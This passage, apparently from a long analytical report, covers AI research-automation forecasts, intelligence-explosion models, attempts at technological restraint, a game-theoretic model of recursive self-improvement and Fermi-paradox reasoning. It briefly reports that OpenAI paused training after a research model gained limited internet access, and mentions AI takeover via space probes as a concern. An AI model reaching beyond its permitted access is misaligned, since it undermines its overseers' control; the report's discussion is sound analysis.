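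### Longer tasks, in tests and at work

A system that leads research has to stay on task for a long time. METR measures this ability with a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years.

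Equal steps on this scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For the AIs, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as ones that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are already well past 30 minutes, so the easier progress below that point can't explain their latest gains.

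More worryingly, the same models do much worse at their developers' own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a time horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

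In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's results gives a task length of about 27 hours for the best model in September. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares results for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

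One reply to Naam is that some tasks people give agents may be impossible. If one in five is, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and a slightly worse one wouldn't reach 80% at any task length. This could make the internal figures far too low. But it probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because real research also involves vague goals, unfamiliar code and results that nobody can check automatically.

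### Can it come up with the ideas?

Inventing a better way to train AI is more central to self-improvement than coding someone else's method. It takes judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and METR's newest tests suggest that AI is still weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

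Neither task required a model to invent a training method, so the results are only indirect evidence about models' ability to come up with research ideas. But both tasks are relevant to automating AI research. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

Developers train models by rewarding success, so the models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. If models can't design good tests, people will have to keep designing them.

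All of this is consistent with METR's estimate of faster progress. If programming takes almost no effort, people with good ideas can test many more of them, and AI improves faster. But as long as people choose the ideas and judge the results, their pace limits the speed-up. AI research in 2026 is partly in the narrow loop and partly still in the broad one, where people choose what to build next, as Maudslay did with his lathes.

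### Would full automation accelerate?

If AI took over all the research, progress would speed up under Jones's model only if doubling the research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this feedback could well outpace the growing difficulty of research. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden the same year, used a central estimate of about 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these figures would mean if research labour grew in step with the software and nothing else limited progress.

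| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter |

At the central estimate, the eleventh doubling would take about a third as long as the first. This acceleration is fairly gentle, and a small error in the estimate could mean a slowdown instead. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to several kinds of research that help one another, such as software and chip design. Feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together, because each relieves some of the limits on the others.

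Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In light of the METR assessment, he now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the last one slightly stronger. But he thinks whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation "still could go either way". Even if it didn't, he thinks automation would make progress two to three times as fast.

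### Thinking fast and waiting for experiments

Davidson is least sure about the middle link. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and a company can't double its stock of chips just because its software has improved. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. For instance, a better researcher might learn as much from three well-chosen experiments as a weaker one does from thirty.

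The table shows three possible cases in which labour and computing power matter equally at first, and then only labour increases. Research speed is the ordinary average of the two in the first row, the square root of their product in the second, and their harmonic mean in the third.

| How well labour replaces computing power | Speed with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
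| Fully | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Partly (Cotra's assumption) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Poorly | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

In the last row, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many artificial researchers a company has. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which row is closest to the truth, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour could hardly replace it at all. With so few companies, they couldn't tell from the data which model was right.

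Davidson argues that the recent speed-up rules out the most pessimistic view, because labour has increased much faster than before while computing power hasn't. The table supports this if METR's central estimate is right. By Cotra's first step, overall progress can double in speed only if algorithms improve at least 2.5 times as fast, which is inconsistent with the last row. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithms need to improve no more than 1.8 times as fast, and the last row could still be true. The conclusion, like the labour estimate, depends on which of METR's figures is closer to the truth.

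A limit could also appear later. Some algorithms may work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them without more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Over longer periods, chip factories and physical experiments would matter more. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI could propose a new law of physics in moments, but confirming it might still depend on how fast a chemical reaction runs.

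They also mention a limit that faster hardware wouldn't remove. They doubt that a modern AI model trained only on writing from before Newton, even with as much text as models get today, could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI can only recombine human concepts, it might master everything people already know and then slow to the pace at which new experiments supply new concepts. The recent wave of AI proofs of famous mathematical problems counts against a strict version of this view, but mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment.

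### What would one success prove?

If AI took over its own development and progress kept accelerating, that would show that a technological civilization can reach self-improving technology in the narrow sense as well as the broad one. On Earth, getting there would have taken about 80 years from the first electronic computers and about 300,000 from the first *Homo sapiens*.

We would learn less from a success on Earth about how often other civilizations succeed. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. It is compatible with one civilization in ten completing this step, and also with nearly all of them doing so. A failure would likewise rule out only rates above 95%.

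Observer selection distorts the evidence for this step less than for the earlier ones, such as the origin of life. Life had to begin on Earth for anybody to ask about it, but people could ask about self-improving AI whether or not it worked. The result would apply only to civilizations that already had computers and researchers trying to automate their own work, and we would still not know how many get that far.

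The date is also a weak guide because it depended partly on choices that could easily have gone differently. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a mechanical general-purpose computer, but nobody ever completed it. In 2012 the model that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously ran on two graphics cards made for video games. A civilization that didn't play video games might have had to wait longer for cheap chips of the right kind.

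Companies also chose how much to invest. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year multiplies by about 9,500 in a decade. If spending had stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would have taken about 23 years to provide the same increase in effective compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms together might have taken about six years, but researchers find many of those algorithms by running experiments on the chips.

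However, several people independently worked out the main method for training neural networks between 1970 and 1986, so no single inventor was essential. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements and only a few to breakthroughs. If one researcher had missed such an improvement, another would probably have found it or something similar. Evidence on multiple discovery also suggests that particular inventors matter less than whether a society keeps searching.

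Both arguments can be right because they concern different timescales. Different decisions about chips and investment could have moved AI's arrival by decades, or perhaps by a century if someone had built Babbage's machine and improved it. If life's history were compressed into one year, a century would last less than a second. Contingent choices would threaten the claim about civilizations only if they stopped the search for many thousands of years or ended it.

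## Can a civilization stall, collapse or choose to stop?

Some conditions might permanently end a civilization's search for better technology. Udell's post on the STEM attractor named two, tyranny and self-destruction. A civilization might also run out of improvements it has the resources to make, repeatedly collapse and rebuild, or decide not to pursue a technology. Each of these is an alternative to the attractor only if it lasts.

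The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and "posthumanity", meaning that technology has radically changed the human condition. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) lists restraint as one possible cause of a plateau. Several of the routes to posthumanity he discusses, such as machine intelligence and human minds copied onto computers, would also produce self-improving technology, though the two aren't the same thing.

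Nick Bostrom's reasoning relies on his technological completion conjecture. It holds that if research and development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. They don't need to aim for a particular technology, because general progress in instruments and theory keeps making neglected ones easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

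Suppose training a self-improving AI costs $1 billion and every country bans it. If chips and programs kept improving at the pace Genewein and colleagues report, the same training would cost about $300 ten years later. If the ban also froze the programs, cheaper chips alone would lower the cost to about $17 million. A ban on one technology therefore gets harder to enforce unless it also covers the technologies it depends on.

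The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try. It also has no deadline, and Bostrom accepts that a rerun of history might produce only slow invention and no Industrial Revolution. So the conjecture supports a tendency toward self-improving technology but implies nothing about its speed. It also applies only while research continues, and in the rival end states research might not continue.

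### Which of these states would last?

Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely. No known physical law requires one. Difficulty alone wouldn't cause one if people can divide the work into feasible steps, because needing many steps would only delay progress. To cause a permanent plateau, a barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology and AI.

But progress can be very slow. In Jones's model of research, if the number of researchers is fixed and β is 3, the time needed to reach a level of technology rises with the cube of that level. A civilization that took 5,000 years to reach its present level would need five million to reach one ten times higher. Bostrom's condition would hold because research would never stop, yet hardly anyone would notice progress in their lifetime. This kind of plateau is evidence against civilizations reaching self-improving technology quickly,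 but not against their tending toward it.

Recurrent collapse is even less stable. A civilization could cycle forever only if it collapsed every time without going extinct and never found a way to prevent the next collapse. Bostrom points out that if each cycle has some chance of ending in a breakthrough or in extinction, and that chance doesn't shrink toward zero fast enough, the cycling must eventually stop. If each cycle had a 5% chance of breakthrough and a 5% chance of extinction, only 12% of civilizations would still be cycling after 20 rounds. Half would eventually break through and half would go extinct. If a cycle took 5,000 years, the average time to either outcome would be 50,000 years.

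This assumes that survivors can rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people would survive but never recover from. A shortage of fuel might prevent recovery, since a second industrial revolution would have to start without the near-surface coal that was available for the first. But survivors would find a lot of refined metal in the ruins.

Extinction is the only outcome certain to stop a civilization permanently, and the share of civilizations that die out before reaching self-improving technology depends on how long they take to get there. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at 30%, or about 0.07% a year if the risk is constant. Bostrom warns that people who expect extinction may be more likely to write books about it. If civilizations faced that risk throughout and needed 100 years on average to reach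 self-improving technology, 93% would get there first. If they needed 1,000 years, 58% would, and if they needed 10,000, only 12% would. Slower progress therefore means that fewer civilizations reach self-improving technology, unless they use the extra time to make themselves safer.

### Growth that outruns invention

Growth could also cause a collapse by itself. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that totals such as wages, patents and crimes rise faster than population. When a city doubles in size, these totals typically rise about 2.3-fold, which is 15% more per person. The growth equation for such a city is, in simplified form,

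**population growth = a × N^β − b × N**

- **N** is the population.
- **β** (beta) measures how strongly output rises with size, and is about 1.2 for many features of modern cities. (It is unrelated to the β in Jones's model.)
- **a** sets how many new people the city's resources can support, and **b** sets how much of those resources goes to maintaining the people already there.

If β is above 1 and the first term is larger than the second, the population reaches infinity at a finite date. A real city would run out of resources first, so before that date it needs an innovation big enough to change the constants and put it on a new curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. The time available is proportional to 1 ÷ N^(β−1), where N is the city's population. With β at 1.2, a city ten times larger has 37% less time, and one a thousand times larger has a quarter of the time.

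Wong and Bartlett propose that a planet-wide civilization faces the same deadlines and eventually can't innovate quickly enough to meet them. They call the resulting collapse asymptotic burnout. A civilization might avoid it through a "homeostatic awakening", in which it realizes where it is heading and gives up unlimited growth in favour of stability. Likavčan (2025) notes in *The Grass of the Universe* that Wong and Bartlett leave a narrow opening for civilizations that keep expanding.

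The shortening deadlines follow from the equation, but applying it to civilizations is an assumption. Wong and Bartlett conjecture that a world connected by the internet behaves like one enormous city, and that alien societies would do the same. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that civilizations needn't behave like cities, because they contain many different societies that can learn from one another's crises. Even cities vary, and for crime in India the average β is 0.87, so larger cities have less crime per person. The equation also gives accelerating population growth for a β above 1, but the world's population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

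Jackson and Criado-Perez also dispute the historical examples. Angkor and Babylon declined, but other societies took over much of what they had built. When Cyrus the Great conquered Babylon in 539 BCE, the Persians reorganized its administration and kept using it. Bostrom likewise counts every known collapse as local, so history contains no example of the event that the model predicts.

Wong and Bartlett say that if β is between 1 and 2, a civilization could in principle go on meeting its deadlines forever, whereas above 2 the deadlines would all fall before a final date. This result depends on the population growing by about the same number of people between deadlines. If it doubles each time, there is a final date even when β is 1.2, because each interval is 13% shorter than the last and the intervals add up to less than eight times the first.

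The claim about technology depends mainly on how long an innovation takes. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilization may fail once its deadlines come much faster than its members can learn. Self-improving technology could remove that limit, because machines might innovate faster than people can learn. But Wong and Bartlett think AI might instead raise β and bring the deadlines closer. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so self-improving technology could either prevent burnout or cause it.

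An awakening wouldn't necessarily stop a civilization from moving toward self-improving technology either. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) also suggest that we may not have seen aliens because civilizations can't sustain exponential growth. But a civilization can keep improving its designs while holding its population and energy use steady, and it would count against the claim only if it stopped improving them.

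### Why rivals make it hard to stop

Most arguments that restraint won't last appeal to competition. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. If a technology makes a society richer or stronger, that society can conquer or outgrow its neighbours, and others copy it to avoid that fate. Eventually the technologies in use are the ones that help societies compete, even if most people would have preferred something else.

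The most important limit of Dafoe's argument is scale. Over centuries and across many countries, competition removes most of the choices that make a society weaker, but people's values and decisions can still shape a technology a great deal within one country over a few years. Competition also has this effect only when rivals are close enough to be a threat and the technology gives a large enough advantage to matter.

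Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders have more reason to support new technology when competition between states is fiercer, because a state that falls behind is open to attack or coercion. Their argument is about adopting technology, which most countries get from abroad, so it gives less reason to think that competition produces new inventions.

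Barnett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to choosing not to use a technology. They say people can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, but nothing else can do what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. By the same logic, they expect any country that refuses advanced AI to fall far behind.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Countries can evidently limit even a decisive weapon. But those limits came after the weapon was invented, and the convergence claim requires only that somebody in a civilization invents self-improving technology. Restraint would refute the claim only if everyone capable of developing the technology held back.

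### Four attempts at restraint

**Guns in Japan.** Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. The technology writer Kevin Kelly writes in *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, an essay in The Technium, that Japanese smiths were exporting their own guns within 50 years and that guns were deciding battles before 1600. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control, and Kelly writes that Japan had banished guns by 1668. He exaggerates, because lords kept arsenals and farmers used matchlocks to scare animals away from crops. But Japanese guns improved very little over the next two centuries.

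American warships arrived in Japan in 1853. The shogunate fell within 15 years, and the country quickly acquired modern weapons. The shoguns had delayed better guns by about 200 years, or roughly a second and a half if the history of life were compressed into one year.

European rulers tried to restrict guns too. Henry VIII of England banned them for anyone earning less than £100 a year, but he couldn't enforce the ban. European kings also had armed neighbours, so they had to keep improving their own armies' guns. Japan's shoguns had defeated their rivals at home, and an ocean separated them from most others. Their restraint ended when a foreign rival arrived, which would never happen to a government that ruled a whole planet. This suggests that a united world could hold back a technology for much longer, though Japan's guns may have stagnated more because of the long peace than because of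 any policy.

Germany has given up nuclear power, at least for now, and the United States mostly delayed it, but the world as a whole did neither. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. In 2024, though, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. China has gone from three reactors in 2000 to more than 50.

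**Human cloning.** Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues admit that this looks like a real counterexample, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to produce a competitive advantage, and that only one human generation has passed since it became feasible.

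They have a point about timing, since even a perfect clone of a great scientist would need 20 years or more to grow up and learn the subject. Drago's complaint about untestable explanations applies less here, because the delay was obvious before anyone decided whether to clone people. Thirty years of restraint therefore shows that people can leave a technology alone when its benefits come slowly, but it is too soon to call that a refusal. The case may be more informative about civilizations that could improve their minds only by breeding. Each round would take them a generation, so they might find it much easier to stop than a civilization with computers.

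The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them worldwide took effect in 1975, though it still has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

The United States stopped developing biological weapons and didn't start again, even though the Soviet Union cheated. It was able to do this partly because it had nuclear weapons, so the case fits the argument about substitutes. Biologists in both countries also kept learning to alter microbes, mostly for medicine. Governments have largely refused to use biological weapons in war, but the ability to make them has grown anyway, much as we would expect from Bostrom's conjecture.

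Cases like these may make restraint look rarer than it is, because historians are unlikely to hear of ideas that people abandoned early, before making a product.

### Could a civilization get better at stopping?

Past failures to coordinate may not predict future ones. In a reply to the Mechanize essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the essay ignores the possibility of humanity's ability to act together changing. Humanity doesn't coordinate well now, but Kulveit thinks it is starting to act more deliberately, and that a civilization able to do so could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that takes power away from humans.

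Some history supports him. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had hundreds of thousands of independent political units about 3,000 years ago. It now has about 200 states, which means that far fewer parties would have to agree to a ban. The table shows how much this could matter by giving the time until there is an even chance that at least one government has abandoned the ban. It assumes that each government has the same small chance of doing so each year, whatever the others do.

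| Yearly chance that a government abandons the ban | One government | Two | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 35 years | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 350 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 35,000 years | 350 years |

A ban would be much easier to maintain in a united world, but even a single government would have to be extraordinarily reliable to keep it for tens of thousands of years. Real governments also watch and punish one another, which could make a ban among several states last longer than the table suggests, or make it collapse all at once after the first violation.

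Bostrom also argues that a ban would have to be global and permanent, and that the means of enforcing it might themselves transform the human condition. For example, a government might need very capable AI to search the world's data for secret AI projects. It would then have to keep that AI from improving itself, and resist using it for research. Kulveit's race could therefore end with a civilization that coordinates very well but has already built much of what it meant to forbid. Lasting restraint is probably most likely if the tools for coordination arrive well before the technology they need to control.

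### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently tested restraint on a small scale. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Pacing the frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

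Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), with a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Delaying one training run has little effect on the field if other research and companies continue.

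If people knew how to build self-improving AI but left it unbuilt for hundreds of thousands of years while continuing other research, humanity would be a counterexample to the convergence claim and strong evidence against Bostrom's conjecture. A six-week delay or a treaty that held for a century would not count against the convergence claim.

Whether restraint can last even a few years may depend on the kind of game rivals are playing. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines two parties, such as companies or countries, each deciding whether to start AI recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, but a single start causes expected damage *r* to each party. In one version, the damage doubles if both start. In the other, it stays at *r*, as it would if the process either always ended in disaster or never did.

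| Damage (*r*) | If damage adds up | If one start is as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither has a reason to start | Stable if both start, and also if neither does |

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. In this model, that happens only if the damage from two starts adds up at least partly and *r* falls in a middle range, which is between 1/2 and 1 when the damage adds up fully. When *r* is above 1, a party that starts hurts itself more than it gains, whatever the other does, if the damage adds up fully. If one start is as dangerous as two, it hurts itself more than it gains only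 when the other side holds back, because a second start brings the benefit without adding damage.

Conitzer compares that last situation to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either of them will burn everything, so a person living there alone wouldn't risk lighting one. But someone who expects the neighbour to light candles may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks people could reach this outcome through habit, if they had always used tiny candles and one day could buy only large ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

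The two kinds of game call for different agreements. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it. In the flammable house, each side wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. By Conitzer's payoffs, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the other side also holds back is greater than 1/*r*, where *r* is the damage. The more damage a party expects, the less it has to trust its rival. It needs to be more than 67% confident if the damage is 3/2, but only more than 10% confident if the damage is 10.

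Talks could therefore help if both sides believe the danger is large. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither government has publicly committed to any delay.

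Conitzer's model gives both parties the same *r*, but nobody knows its value. In October he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Its members' proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing the resulting AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining completely different outcomes. If the parties to an agreement disagree that much, the one that expects the least damage has the most reason to start, and the others may start too once they expect it to do so.

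## What does the absence of visible alien civilizations tell us?

The stalls, collapses and bans in human history all happened on one planet, and other civilizations would give us more cases. The average rocky planet in our galaxy is about 2.5 billion years older than the Earth, according to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026). If life is common and usually takes as long as it did here to produce technology, most technological species had an enormous head start on us. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos "Where is everybody?" in 1950, and nobody has yet found a trace of another technological species.

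If most civilizations quickly reach self-improving technology, whether we would see them depends on what they do next. Some writers think the technology would soon make them invisible to us. Others think it would spread them across the galaxy and make them hard to miss.

### A few centuries after radio

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposed the Intelligence Principle, which is that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He thinks any society that passes up the chance risks losing out to competitors. In his timetable, civilizations remain biological for about a century after their first electronic computers, then combine biology and machines for up to 1,000 years. After that they become "postbiological", meaning that AI has replaced flesh-and-blood minds. Dick calculates that only one civilization in a million is still biological if civilizations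 last a billion years, and one in ten if they last 10,000 years.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute, says in Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* that a civilization with radio will have computers within 50 years, and probably AI another 50 to 100 years after that. Wall (2016), in *Electronic E.T.*, quotes him saying that AI might take until 2100 or 2250 and that it doesn't matter which.

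The philosopher Susan Schneider also expects artificial minds to take over soon after a civilization invents radio, an idea she calls the "short window observation". In an essay for Nautilus, she suggests that the transition may take a few hundred years, judging by humans, "the only example we have".

Dick admits the same limitation. He says no theory of cultural evolution can predict even our own future, so he has to extend current trends. All three extrapolate from Earth, so their agreement is no stronger as evidence than a single observation.

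A single observation can still give some evidence about speed. Suppose AI takes over its own improvement on Earth 150 years after the invention of radio. If every civilization with radio has the same constant chance of this each year, the 95% range for the average wait after radio is about 40 to 6,000 years. Even 6,000 years is very short compared with the history of life. But the calculation assumes that other civilizations have the same chance as ours.

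### Too advanced to notice

If the transition is usually this fast, civilizations may not stay recognizable for long. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, models this with a range of technology that we can detect. Below a level Kmin, a civilization's signals are too weak to notice from another star. Above Kmax, it has moved on to technology that our instruments can't pick up. The time it spends in between is

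**detectable period = ln(Kmax ÷ Kmin) ÷ α**

Here α is the growth rate of technology, which equals 0.69 divided by the doubling time. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the detectable period is about 20 times the doubling time.

He also makes optimistic assumptions about planets, life and intelligence, which together imply that one new technological civilization appears in the galaxy each century. The last column of the table uses that rate.

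| Doubling time | Kind of civilization | Detectable period | Detectable in the galaxy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Slow growth, as before industry | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | Like the later twentieth century | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | Rapid, with AI helping | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | Driven by self-improving AI | 20 years | 0.2 |

If one civilization appeared per century, 100 million would have appeared over ten billion years. In the last row, they could all still exist, and most of the time we could not detect any of them. The millionfold range matters much less than the doubling time, because a range a billion times wider would make each period only 2.5 times as long.

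The doubling times are rough. Garrett takes the first two from the inventor Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled every century until about 1900 and every 25 years by 1950, but there is no agreed way to measure knowledge. The model also assumes that each civilization grows at a constant rate, whereas the claim about self-improving technology is that growth speeds up. If the first doubling took 100 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all 20 would take less than 200 years instead of 2,000. Plateaus would slow growth, as Garrett acknowledges, and so would a ban on some technologies.

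The more important assumption is that advanced technology is invisible to us. Garrett's best evidence for this is that within 50 years people went from a few powerful radio transmitters to billions of weak, directional devices. But he also cites simulations in which an advanced civilization could detect the combined leakage from our mobile networks and radar. He adds that a more capable civilization might build better beacons, or leave some running for thousands of years, and that structures for collecting starlight could last for millions of years.

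His model also implies that searches will tend to find slow-growing civilizations, because these stay detectable for longer. If equal numbers of civilizations had doubling times of 100, 25 and 5 years, 77% of those detectable at any moment would be the slowest kind and 4% the fastest. The bias would be far stronger for civilizations that stopped growing. Suppose one in a million stayed at a detectable level for 100 million years, while the rest passed through it in a century. Half of the civilizations we could detect would then be stalled. Finding an ancient civilization that had hardly changed would prove that long stalls happen, but we could infer little from it about how common they are.

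By the same arithmetic, the silence is hard to explain if long stalls are common. If one new civilization in a hundred stalled at a detectable level of technology for a million years, there would be about 100 such civilizations in the galaxy now.

In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) use the absence of detected civilizations to limit how long such civilizations typically last. They suppose that a million planets each produce one technological civilization at some point during five billion habitable years. If civilizations lasted 5,000 years on average, we would expect one to exist at any given time, and that one could be us. If they lasted much longer, we would expect others to exist now. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that 5,000 years is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. With ten times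 as many suitable planets the limit would be 500 years, and with a tenth as many it would be 50,000. Civilizations could also stay within the limit by becoming undetectable, as Garrett suggests, rather than dying out.

### Why fast growth might make them easier to see

The civilizations Garrett describes advance but leave little for anyone to notice. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that a spacefaring civilization would spread through its whole galaxy even if it expanded very slowly. They imagine ships no faster than today's space probes, with a range of about 33 light years. Each settled system launches one every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. A trip to a nearby star takes up to about 100,000 years, during which the stars drift past one another and carry the colonies near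 new stars. The colonies mix through the galaxy like a gas and fill it within 100 million to a billion years, at most a tenth of the galaxy's age.

This requires a ship that still works after tens of thousands of years and can then start a colony. Wright and colleagues treat that as an engineering problem rather than a physical limit. They may be right, but nobody has built a machine that lasts anywhere near that long.

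They also expect growing civilizations to use more energy. Humanity's energy supply doubled in about 30 years. In about 400 years at that rate, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and in about 1,400, the Sun's entire output. Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as waste heat, which infrared telescopes can detect whatever technology produced it. Wright's team later searched other galaxies for this heat. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports that the team found no galaxy obviously dominated by such a civilization.

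Garrett and Wright disagree mainly about whether energy use grows as technology improves. On Earth, computers have become vastly more efficient while their total electricity use has grown, which favours Wright so far. But we can't infer from a few decades of computing whether that growth would continue for thousands of years.

Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed a model in which expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby aliens", are easy to see but we still see none. New civilizations can't evolve in space that grabby aliens have already taken over, so because of observer selection, young civilizations always find themselves somewhere the expansion hasn't reached. They might still see it coming, but how far in advance depends on its speed. If an expansion begins a million light years away and moves at 10% of the speed of light, its light reaches us nine million years before the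 aliens do. At 90%, we get only about 110,000 years of warning. Very fast expansion would therefore leave outside observers little time to see it.

Ivliev agrees that advanced civilizations would expand but doubts that they would be easy to see. He considers a civilization whose AI can run and repair factories in space. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more on arrival, there could be a million to a billion of them within a few million years. A civilization could do this to preserve its knowledge in case of disaster at home, without wanting an empire.

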